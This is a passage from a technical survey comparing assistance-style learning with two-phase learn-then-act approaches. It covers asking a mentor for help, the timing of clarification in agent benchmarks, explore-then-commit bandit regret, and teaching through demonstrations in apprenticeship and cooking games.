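In a run of one million steps with 100 questions, the proof's recipe gives √(100 × 1,000,000) = 10,000 sections, so at least 9,900 of them never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 495,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about e^(−12.4), or 4 in a million.

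The theorem covers a robot that asks only at the start, if it asks few questions compared with the length of the run. It also covers a robot that spreads the same number of questions over the run, so it isn't by itself a reason to prefer assistance.

The choice of when to ask matters more if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero as the run gets longer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward.

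They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent starts with no information about which is which. No learner can solve this by trial and error, but a learner can solve it by asking a mentor one question.

In the later paper, regret is the difference between the total reward the mentor and the agent would earn from the same starting point. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the run under these assumptions:

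- A mentor demonstrates an action whenever the agent asks.
- The agent sees the full state of the world.
- Local generalization holds for the effects of actions on the world.
- The agent can tell how far its present state is from earlier states in which it asked for help.
- The agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and this set is simple enough to learn. (Formally, it has a finite VC dimension if the states are not too concentrated in a small region, or a finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary may choose them.)

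The agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm in familiar states. Before taking an action, it looks for an earlier, similar state in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random throughout the run to keep correcting its estimate of the mentor's policy.

The rate at which the algorithm asks questions can fall slowly. If a single number describes each state, it asks about 1,000 random questions in 10,000 steps (10%) and about a million in 100 million steps (1%). With ten numbers per state, the rate is still about 43% after 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues say the method isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar states.

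A learner that asks only at the start can fail even when all these assumptions hold. Suppose mushrooms vary along a scale from 0 to 1, and the mentor keeps those below 0.75 and throws the rest away. Only mushrooms from 0 to 0.5 grow in spring, and only those from 0.5 to 1 grow in autumn.

A robot that asks only in spring sees the mentor keep every mushroom. Suppose it then keeps every mushroom in autumn, when half are bad, and that a bad mushroom's chance of poisoning someone equals its distance above 0.75. That chance averages 12.5% for the bad mushrooms and 6.25% for all autumn mushrooms, so the robot's chance of getting through 100 of them without a poisoning is 0.9375^100, or about 0.16%. Throwing away every autumn mushroom would be safe but would waste the good half. A robot that asks when something looks unfamiliar would ask again in autumn.

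The problem would mostly disappear if the same kinds of mushroom grew all year, because early answers would be a good guide to later cases. It would also disappear if the robot could show the mentor pictures of autumn mushrooms in spring, but in Plaut's models the agent can ask only about its current situation.

### Late information in long computer tasks

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much late information helps AI agents that have already started work. They used 84 variants of computer tasks, each with information missing from the instructions. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (software tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

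Four language models attempted these tasks in more than 6,000 runs. In most runs, the researchers inserted the missing information as a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the model usually took with full instructions. In other runs, the agent had full instructions from the start or never got the missing information. The success rate is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

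*Goal* information concerns what the agent should produce, such as a CSV file. *Input* information concerns where to find the data, and *constraint* information concerns rules that the result must follow. The clearest results were:

| Missing information | Full instructions | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
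| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents with full instructions. Learning it at 30% gave only about a quarter of that benefit, and by 70% the benefit was gone. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file but the agents chose JSON by default. When they learned the right format at 50%, two of the three models had to discard several actions and start again. At 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

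The party robot loses less from a late answer than an agent on an MCP-Atlas task does, because it earns reward minute by minute and can use whatever time is left. If it starts on a guess and can change tasks, an answer after 70 minutes is still worth 13, compared with 50 at the start. MCP-Atlas tasks are short (6 to 20 actions), and only the final result counts.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway through a task. Agents can often make up for its absence by exploring, for example by looking through a database until they find the right table. But input and goal information differ less than this conclusion suggests. On MCP-Atlas, input information raised success by 0.13 when it arrived 10% of the way through the task, but by only 0.03 at 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, both kinds of information still helped at 90%. The sharp fall for goal information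 therefore comes from one benchmark, where it is based on 18 combinations of model and task. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which would hide some of the effect of timing.

According to the paper's abstract, delaying any kind of clarification past the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. The constraint results contradict this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned it, and the body of the paper acknowledges that late constraints didn't push success below that baseline. On MCP-Atlas, constraint information made almost no difference at any time, because success reached no more than 12% even with full instructions. Agents that got input information late were less successful there, at 25% compared with 33%,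 but this is a difference of only about two of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The main experiment doesn't test when agents should ask, because the researchers switched off the tool for asking questions and the agents didn't know that more information was coming. They couldn't keep options open or do independent work first, as JQTP would. The study also didn't measure how much is lost while an agent waits idle for an answer, or how much effort answering takes.

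In a separate test, three of the models could ask questions during office tasks and were told that critical information might be missing. Each model completed 100 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, on average halfway through, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Although GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude, it succeeded in 3% of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The models may differ in other ways, but Gulati and colleagues suggest that the quality of the questions may have mattered more than their number.

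## How much is lost when acting itself teaches?

A robot can learn what a person wants from her reactions to its ordinary work, without asking her anything. An action is *partly informative* if it earns reward and also reveals something about θ. A two-phase robot collects the reward from such an action but can't use the information, because it stops learning once it starts acting.

### Ten dinners

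Suppose a robot cooks ten stews for someone who is equally likely to prefer hot or mild food. Each stew earns 1 if it matches her taste and 0 if it doesn't. The robot can't make a medium stew, and her reaction to the first one reveals her taste with certainty.

The assistance robot guesses at the first dinner, which earns 0.5 on average, and then serves the right stew nine times. It earns 9.5. What the two-phase robot earns depends on whether it can ask her beforehand:

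| Question before the first dinner | Two-phase | Assistance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| not available | 5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| costs 3 | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| free | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With no question available, the two-phase robot picks a stew and serves it ten times, for an expected reward of 5. If getting a truthful answer reduces the reward by 3, the robot still asks, because 10 − 3 is more than 5. The assistance robot would give up at most 0.5 for the same answer, because guessing once loses only 0.5 on average.

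The number of dinners matters most when the robot can't ask. Over N dinners, the assistance robot earns N − 0.5 and the two-phase robot earns N/2, so the gap is (N − 1)/2. This is 49.5 for a hundred dinners and always 0.5 below the value of perfect information. If the robot can get the answer by giving up 3 units of reward, the gap is 2.5 for six or more dinners.

Less reliable reactions reduce the gap only slightly. Suppose each reaction points to the right stew 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the robot knows this error rate. It serves whichever stew the reactions so far favour. Its chance of being right rises from 0.5 at the first dinner to 0.8 at the second and 0.98 at the tenth, so it earns about 8.7 in total, while the two-phase robot still earns 5.

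In these examples the robot learns equally well from either stew, so it never has to give up reward to learn. That changes if the menu again includes the medium stew, worth 0.7 to either kind of person, and she reacts to it in the same way whatever her taste. The two-phase robot without a question then serves medium every time and earns 7. The assistance robot serves the hot stew first, which lowers its expected reward that evening by 0.2, and then earns 1 instead of 0.7 at each of the other nine dinners. It earns 9.5 again, so the gap is 2.5. If there were only one dinner, the assistance robot would also serve medium, because it would have no later chance to use what it learned.

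The robot can also learn by watching the person do part of the task. If she cooks the first dinner herself, with an effort penalty of 0.2, she gets the stew she likes and the robot learns which one it is. The robot learns this even if she isn't trying to teach it, as long as she cooks what she likes. A two-phase robot that is allowed to watch at the start scores 9.8, the same as the assistance robot.

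### Feedback on delivered work as a two-armed bandit

One reaction is rarely enough to tell what someone wants. The standard model of learning from many noisy reactions is the *two-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a player pulls one of two arms and receives a random payment. Each arm has its own average payment, which the player doesn't know.

Suppose an assistant writes product descriptions for the owner of an online shop, in either a short or a detailed style. The owner rates every description. This maps onto the bandit as follows:

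- The two styles are the arms, and T is the number of descriptions.
- θ is the pair of average ratings that the owner would give the two styles.
- Each rating is the true average for that style plus random noise. In the results below, the noise follows a normal distribution with variance 1.
- Δ is the difference between the two averages, which is what the assistant loses each time it uses the worse style.
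- *Regret* is the total expected loss compared with always using the better style.

The ratings inform the assistant but don't change the shop, so the problem is communicative. For a given θ, two strategies' regrets differ by the same amount as the rewards they earn.

A strategy that can switch styles after any rating is an assistance policy. An explore-then-commit strategy tries both styles up to some stopping time and then keeps to one. It delivers real work while it explores, so it isn't quite a two-phase policy, but we can treat each trial as a question ("How do you like this one?") that adds Δ to the regret if the style is the worse one and nothing otherwise. The bandit therefore isolates the loss from the second restriction, that the assistant learns nothing after it commits. If the first restriction also applied and the assistant could ask no other questions, it would have to guess,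 and its average regret would be TΔ/2.

### What committing costs

In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) worked out how fast regret must grow with T for each kind of strategy. They considered only strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the two averages are. Their explore-then-commit strategies alternate between the two arms until they stop exploring, at a time that can depend on the data or be fixed in advance.

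The table gives the leading term of the lowest achievable regret. The numbers in brackets are for 100,000 descriptions and a difference of 0.2, and log is the natural logarithm.

| Strategy | Δ unknown | Δ known |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning throughout | 2 log T/Δ (115) | log T/(2Δ) (29) |
| Explores until the data are clear, then commits | 4 log T/Δ (230) | log T/Δ (58) |
| Explores for a fixed length, then commits | no suitable length | 4 log T/Δ (230) |

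Committing doubles the regret, whether or not the assistant knows Δ. When Δ is known, fixing the length of the trial in advance multiplies the regret by a further factor of four. When Δ is unknown, no fixed length suits every case, because a small Δ needs a far longer trial than a large one.

Regret can double while the total reward falls only slightly. With an unknown Δ, the extra loss from committing is about 115, counting only the leading terms, while guessing one style at the start would lose 10,000 on average. Ten times as many descriptions would add only 23 to the extra loss. In the ten-dinner example with no question, the gap grew in proportion to the number of dinners because the two-phase robot never got any information, whereas an assistant that explores before committing gets nearly all the information it needs.

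The leading terms describe what happens as T becomes very large, and they can be far off at realistic lengths. For a fixed trial of n descriptions in each style, Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, gives the exact regret:

regret = Δn + (Δ/2)(T − 2n) erfc(Δ√n/2).

The first term is the loss during the trial. The second is the expected loss from committing to the wrong style, where erfc is the complementary error function and half its value here is the probability of choosing wrongly. For 100,000 descriptions and a difference of 0.2, this gives:

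| Trials of each style | Lost during the trial | Expected loss from a wrong choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1,570 | 1,590 |
| 486 | 97 | 18 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 200 |

The best fixed length is 486 trials of each style, and its regret is half the 230 that the leading term suggests.

An assistant that knows Δ can do better by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Garivier and colleagues use a rule from Abraham Wald's 1940s work on statistical testing, which stops when one style's total rating is ahead by log(TΔ²)/Δ points, or about 41 here. Reaching that lead takes about 210 trials of each style on average, and the total regret is roughly 47.

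Garivier and colleagues also simulated their strategies with a difference Δ of 0.2. The regrets roughly matched the theory and came out in the predicted order over long runs, but not over short ones. The explore-then-commit strategy for an unknown Δ did very well at first and fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10. At this Δ, TΔ² reaches 10 after 250 descriptions, so the theory gives little reason to avoid committing when there are only a few hundred descriptions to write.

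### Why the factor is two

A wrong commitment loses Δ in nearly every remaining round, so the assistant can accept only about a 1/T chance of making one. That requires about log T of evidence. After n ratings of a style, the assistant has nd²/2 of evidence against the style's true average being d away from its observed average.

Suppose the short style really is better by Δ, and the assistant has alternated between the styles, n times each. The possibility that is hardest to rule out is that the two averages meet in the middle, with the short style Δ/2 worse than it seems and the detailed style Δ/2 better. The evidence against this is

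n(Δ/2)²/2 + n(Δ/2)²/2 = nΔ²/4.

Setting this equal to log T gives n = 4 log T/Δ². Each trial of the detailed style loses Δ, so the regret is 4 log T/Δ.

An assistant that keeps learning spends most of its time on the style that looks better. If it is right, this adds no regret, and it collects thousands of ratings of the short style, so it soon knows that style's average almost exactly. It then only has to rule out that the detailed style is Δ better than it seems. After n detailed descriptions, the evidence against that is nΔ²/2, so n = 2 log T/Δ² is now enough, which halves the regret. In the running example, the assistant needs about 576 descriptions in the worse style instead of 1,151.

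The same reasoning works when the assistant knows Δ. If it also knows the short style's average, the detailed style's average must be either Δ below or Δ above it. These are 2Δ apart, so the evidence is 2nΔ². An assistant that has alternated between the styles must rule out the possibility that the two averages are swapped, and its evidence is only nΔ².

The penalty can be smaller with more than two options, because the ratings of the best option help in every comparison. If all the other options are equally good, a well-designed explore-then-commit strategy has at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the optimal regret for K options, to leading order. This factor is 2 for two options, 1.5 for five and 1.33 for ten. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that this is the most favourable case, and that the factor is close to 2 when two options are much better than the rest. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification*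 (2024) cites a later proof by Degenne and colleagues that committing after an optimal search for the best option never achieves the optimal regret.

### When the difference could be any size

The results so far hold Δ fixed while T grows. *Minimax regret* is the regret at the value of Δ that makes it largest for the given T.

The loss is greatest when the difference Δ between the two styles is neither large nor tiny, because the assistant finds the better style quickly if Δ is large, and mistakes hardly matter if Δ is tiny. The assistant needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect a difference of Δ, and each trial of the worse style loses Δ, so it loses about 1/Δ while learning. If it never learns, it loses about TΔ over T descriptions. The two losses are equal when Δ is 1/√T, and each is then about √T, or 1,000 for a million descriptions.

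Committing doesn't change this rate when there are two arms. Garivier and colleagues prove that their explore-then-commit strategy for an unknown Δ has regret of at most 32√T + 2Δ, compared with their bound of 33√T + Δ for a strategy that keeps learning. Both bounds grow as √T, but they are upper limits, so they don't show which strategy does better.

The result depends on the assistant using the data to decide when to stop the trial. Suppose it must instead fix n in advance without knowing Δ. If Δ is 1, the trial loses n. If Δ is about 1/√n, the assistant often picks the wrong style, which loses about T/√n. The worst-case regret is smallest when these losses are equal, at n = T^(2/3), and is then of order T^(2/3). For a million descriptions, the regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000 (ignoring constant factors).

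Kock, Preinerstorfer and Veliyev (2018), in *Functional Sequential Treatment Allocation*, proved a similar result for goals other than a high average. In their setting, a policy maker assigns people to treatments one at a time and judges each treatment by a *functional*, meaning some feature of the whole distribution of outcomes. One example is Gini welfare, the average outcome minus half the average difference between the outcomes of two randomly chosen people.

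Suppose a canteen can serve a dish that half the diners rate 1 and the other half rate 0.2, or a dish that everyone rates 0.55. The first dish has the higher average rating, 0.6. But two random diners' ratings of it differ by 0.4 on average, and Gini welfare subtracts half that difference from the average rating, so the first dish scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while the second scores 0.55.

For almost any such goal, every explore-then-commit policy in their paper has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3). A policy that keeps learning achieves about √T, up to a logarithmic factor. If the trial's length can't grow with T, perhaps because nobody knows how many people will arrive, the worst-case regret of committing grows linearly with T.

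This loss comes from fixing the trial length in advance, though, not from the choice of goal. Kock and colleagues define explore-then-commit policies as ones whose trial length is set before any outcomes are seen, and their theorem also applies when the goal is the ordinary average. They cite an earlier policy that eliminates treatments as evidence builds up and loses only about √T for goals that depend smoothly on the mean and variance. With two treatments, such a policy tries both until it drops one, so it is an explore-then-commit strategy with a flexible stopping time.

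### When acting teaches nothing

In some problems, no strategy beats committing after a fixed trial by more than constant and logarithmic factors. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (Chen and Al Kontar, 2025) studies one such problem, in which an agent handles a stream of cases, such as bolts from a factory or patients at a clinic. The agent can pay for tests on each case before making a final decision. It has to learn how the test results are related to know which tests it can skip.

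The agent never finds out whether a decision it made without full testing was right. If a factory rejects a bolt after one quick test, nobody learns what the other tests would have shown.

The simplest example has a single test, which costs 0.75 and reveals whether a part is good. A wrong decision costs 1. Either slightly more or slightly fewer than half the parts are good, so accepting every part and rejecting every part differ in average cost by a small amount ε per part. Both cost about 0.5 per part, so testing is always about 0.25 worse than the better of the two, but it is the only way to learn which one is better.

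The agent needs about 1/ε² tests to find out, and loses about 0.25/ε² by running them. If it doesn't find out, it may lose ε on every part, or εT in total. In the worst case, ε is about T^(−1/3), and both losses are of order T^(2/3). With a million parts, ε is then about 0.01, and the agent either runs around 10,000 tests, losing about 2,500, or risks losing 10,000.

In the bandit, each trial of the worse style loses only Δ, so testing loses little when the styles are nearly equally good. Here every test loses about 0.25, even when little depends on the answer, which raises the worst-case rate from √T to T^(2/3).

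It also removes the advantage of mixing learning with acting. Skipping the test on a part saves money but teaches the agent nothing, so the agent can do all its testing at the start. Chen and Al Kontar prove that running every test on about the first T^(2/3) cases and then committing to one policy achieves the best possible rate in T, apart from logarithmic factors. The gap may still be positive, because their result allows differences in constant factors.

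The problem that Krueger and colleagues studied, where an agent must give up some reward to see what it earned, has the same structure. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) includes bandits with paid observations among problems whose minimax regret is of order T^(2/3).

These rates belong to a general classification of problems with a finite number of actions and possible observations. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) proves that the minimax regret of every such problem falls into one of four classes, and *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) describes them in terms of the price of information. In the kitchen, they would look roughly like this:

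| Price of useful information | Minimax regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none needed | 0 | One dish is best for everyone |
| low | about √T | The person reacts to each dinner |
| high | T^(2/3) | She gives her opinion only when asked, and asking is costly |
| not available | proportional to T | She never reacts and the robot can't ask |

The restriction on learning while acting can move a robot down this table. If the person reacts to every dinner, an assistance robot is in the second row. A two-phase robot ignores her reactions, so it is in the third row if it can ask questions that carry a penalty and in the fourth if it can't. If she never reacts, both robots start in the third row, and the restriction removes nothing the assistance robot could have used.

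Chen and Al Kontar also show that separation can be harmful even when feedback is incomplete. In a second problem, an agent chooses which environmental sensors to run. Its reward is the amount of information in the readings it collects, minus the cost of running the sensors. It still doesn't see readings from the sensors it leaves off, but its reward no longer depends on them. By running the same sensors repeatedly, it can estimate how much their readings are worth. An algorithm that gradually eliminates the worse sets of sensors then achieves regret of about √T.

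### Going back for a second look

A strategy doesn't have to reconsider after every rating to avoid the factor of two. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, add one more round of exploration. For the shop assistant, their strategy has four stages:

1. Try both styles equally often for a short time.
2. Use the better-looking style for a longer time, which pins down its average.
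3. Go back to the other style and try only that one, until the comparison is clear.
4. Use the winner for all the remaining descriptions.

The second stage adds little regret, because the assistant is probably already using the right style. By the third stage, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the other style, just as it is for an assistant that never stops learning. Jin and colleagues prove that the regret matches the optimal leading terms, 2 log T/Δ when Δ is unknown and log T/(2Δ) when it is known.

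This advantage can take a very long time to appear. With 100,000 descriptions and a known difference of 0.2, their recipe tries each style 420 times in the first stage. That stage alone loses 84, while the single-stage strategy with Wald's stopping rule loses about 47 in total.

Extra stages are most useful when feedback arrives in batches, as it would if the owner rated the descriptions only at the end of each month. Jin and colleagues show that, for two arms, a fixed number of batches is enough to reach the optimal leading term, however large T is. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that two batches are not enough. The assistant must choose the length of the first batch before it has any ratings. A batch long enough to detect a difference of 0.1 is about four times longer than necessary when the difference is 0.2.

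Very few batches are needed to achieve the worst-case rate. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) cites proofs that committing after a single batch of exploration gives regret of order T^(2/3), and that using a number of batches proportional to log log T reduces it to about √T. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the second result to more than two arms. For a million rounds, log log T is about 2.6. A team that collects feedback and updates its assistant a few times could therefore avoid most of the worst-case loss from committing once.

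### What counts as committing

The factor of two also depends on how we define exploration. Garivier and colleagues require an explore-then-commit strategy to alternate between the arms until it stops exploring. Balsubramani rederives their lower bounds by a different route and points out that this requirement is essential. Without it, a strategy could keep learning until the last round and still formally count as explore-then-commit, because its whole run could be classed as exploration, and it would have no penalty.

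Garivier and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and call such a strategy artificial. They defend alternation as the best way to find the better of two arms when exploration is the only aim.

The four-stage strategy avoids the penalty without using the loophole, because it does stop learning. In the example with 100,000 descriptions, it makes its final choice after about 2,300 of them on average and never changes it. Its first three stages amount to one exploration phase in which the assistant uses the two styles unequally. Since the strategy still reaches the optimal leading term for very large T, the factor of two must come from exploring both styles equally, not from stopping learning.

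## What changes when the person adapts to the machine?

So far, the person has behaved the same way whichever robot she faced. But a person who knows the robot is learning from her can choose what to show it. The comparison is then between pairs of policies, one for the person and one for the robot. A two-phase robot may do badly just because the person showed it the wrong things.

### The apprenticeship game

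Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this choice in an *apprenticeship game*. In the learning phase, the person and the robot take turns acting, and each sees what the other does. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone and learns nothing more about θ, so it should maximize the mean reward under its beliefs about θ. Because the game fixes these two phases, any improvement within it has to come from the person teaching better or the robot interpreting better.

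Many methods for learning from demonstrations assume an *expert demonstrator*, who takes whichever action earns her the most reward at that moment, as if no robot were watching. The robot's best response to such a person is inverse reinforcement learning, but once the robot responds that way, she may do better by departing from expert demonstration.

The office-supplies example shows why. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, so an expert demonstrator makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only at θ = 0.5, where all her options are worth the same.

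After seeing two staples, a robot that expects an expert believes θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which it values at 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each. After two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. After one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

Now suppose the person's θ is 0.49 and she knows how the robot will respond:

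| She makes | Worth of her items | Robot makes | Worth of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | **51.00** |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.1 | 45.08 |

She loses 0.02 on her own items by making one of each, but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The gain is larger because the robot makes far more items than she does.

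The three totals are 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. 51 is at least as large as the other two when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554, so one of each is her best choice in that range. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she behaves this way, because one of each still implies a mean θ of 0.5, and two staples now imply a mean of about 0.22, which makes 90 staples an even better response. The two policies are best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify them as the optimal equilibrium.

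They use the example to prove that expert demonstration need not be a best response. If π^E is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π, there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

This example shows that such games exist, but not that they are common or that the loss is large. The expert and her robot earn 92 × 3/4 = 69 on average, and the optimal pair earns 25/92 more, or about 69.27. A pair whose robot knew θ from the start would earn about 69.28. Teaching therefore recovers nearly everything that expert demonstration loses, but the gain is only about 0.4% of the total.

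A person can also adapt too much to the machine. In the earlier version of this example, she made one of each for any θ between 1/3 and 2/3. She and her robot earn about 68.1 that way, less than the expert and her robot earn.

### Teaching a robot to navigate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in 2016. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for each square was a sum of features, such as closeness to certain points, weighted by a list of weights θ. The robot inferred these weights using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method.

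The expert demonstrator headed for the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. The teaching demonstrator chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to be clear to the robot. In the illustrated example, this path visited both areas of high reward.

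The experiment used 500 random reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. In both cases, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstration, and its inferred reward function was closer to the true one. Teaching was an approximate best response, so a better teacher might have gained more.

The benefit also depended on how rational the robot expected the person to be. The robot did best when it expected her to act well but imperfectly. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from her path. If it expected perfect behaviour, many values of θ predicted the same path, so her path couldn't show which one was hers.

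### Bad demonstrations or separate phases?

Both robots in this simulation were two-phase, so the difference between them does not come from separating learning from acting. When a two-phase system performs poorly, the cause may be uninformative demonstrations, the separation of phases, or both.

Suppose a person cooks one meal while a robot watches, and the robot then cooks ten hot or mild stews, as in the ten-dinner example. On her own, she would make porridge, which is worth 1 to her but doesn't reveal how she likes her stew. Making a stew would reveal her taste, but it is worth only 0.8 to her after subtracting the extra effort. Her reaction to the robot's first stew would reveal it too, but a two-phase robot can't use that reaction.

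| The person cooks | Two-phase robot | Assistance robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| porridge, for herself | 6.0 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| stew, to teach | 10.8 | 10.8 | 0 |

We measure the loss from separate phases by comparing entries across a row, where the person's behaviour is fixed and the robot changes. The loss from uninformative demonstrations is 4.8, the difference between the entries in the first column, where the robot stays two-phase and the person's demonstrations change.

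Going from the top left of the table to the bottom right also gains 4.8. A developer who made both changes at once might credit the whole improvement to assistance, although teaching alone would have achieved it. The two losses can't be added, because either change gives the robot the same missing information.

If the person adapts to whichever robot she has, the gap should be measured between the best person-robot pair of each kind. Here both pairs earn 10.8, so the gap is zero. If the teaching meal were worth only 0.4 to her, she would still teach the two-phase robot, for a total of 10.4. With the assistance robot, she would make porridge and let it learn from her reaction, earning 10.5, so the gap would be 0.1. The gap can't exceed what she loses by teaching, provided she can reveal everything the robot needs before it acts.

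### When the person and the robot anticipate each other

Two studies use cooking games to compare an expert demonstrator with one who teaches, when the robot can learn throughout the game. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person and a robot preparing one of four recipes together. The person can't tell the robot which recipe she wants, and they score only if they make that recipe.

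In one pair, the person acted as though the robot already knew the recipe, and the robot interpreted her actions accordingly. In the other, she took account of what the robot would infer, and the robot expected her to. The parameter β measures how reliably she chose the best action:

| β | Expert and literal robot | Teacher and robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
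| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Neither pair had separate phases, so these large differences aren't evidence about the two-phase gap. They also combine a change in the person's behaviour with a change in how the robot interprets it. In a simpler game with two recipes, the person took the same actions in both pairs. She wanted soup, but the robot initially believed she wanted salad. At one point she waited instead of adding spinach, and only the robot that expected teaching worked out that someone who wanted salad would have added it.

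Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in larger games. The optimal pair always made the right recipe, while the expert and her robot failed up to half the time.

In the paper's example, a sandwich needs one meat and two slices of bread, and a soup needs one meat, one slice of bread and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. An expert who wants a sandwich might add bread, but she might also do that for soup. A person who is teaching the robot adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but with a robot that understands the signal, they can finish the sandwich on the next turn by adding one slice each.

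Sometimes no demonstration can help unless the robot expects to be taught. In the block-building game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot that assumes the person is an expert working alone will misread her block at the side and complete the wrong shape if it initially gives the shape she wants a probability below 1/3. Being more rational doesn't help her, because her only other move, placing a block on top, would also spoil the shape. The office-supplies robot was easier to teach because it already interpreted one of each item the way she needed.

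### Do people teach without being told how?

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) tested whether people change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. For the two goals where the choice of route could make the destination clearer, people who were showing the goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

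In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid on which some colours of tile were safe and others lost points. Those showing which colours were safe took detours across them and often went back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people only doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points, so the detours gave extra information with almost no loss of points.

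Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards better from people who were showing the task, even though it assumed they were only doing it. Because the learner stayed the same and only the demonstrations changed, the comparison isolates the benefit of teaching in a two-phase system. It also suggests that telling demonstrators the robot will learn from them is an easy way to improve such a system.

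People can still leave things out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on the product β_i θ_i for each feature i, where θ_i is how much the person cares about the feature and β_i is how consistently she attends to it. If β_i is zero, every value of θ_i predicts the same behaviour, so further demonstrations of the same kind don't help identify θ_i.

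Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It tells her which ones it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. The robot still collects all its evidence before it acts on what it has learned, so a two-phase system can also use this method.

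People can also adapt to the response model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways to make people's comparisons fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. One method trains people to follow a particular model, and another changes the question they answer. Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

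In these examples, someone calculated both policies together to find the optimal pairs. A real person and assistant would have to find such a pair separately. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this problem.

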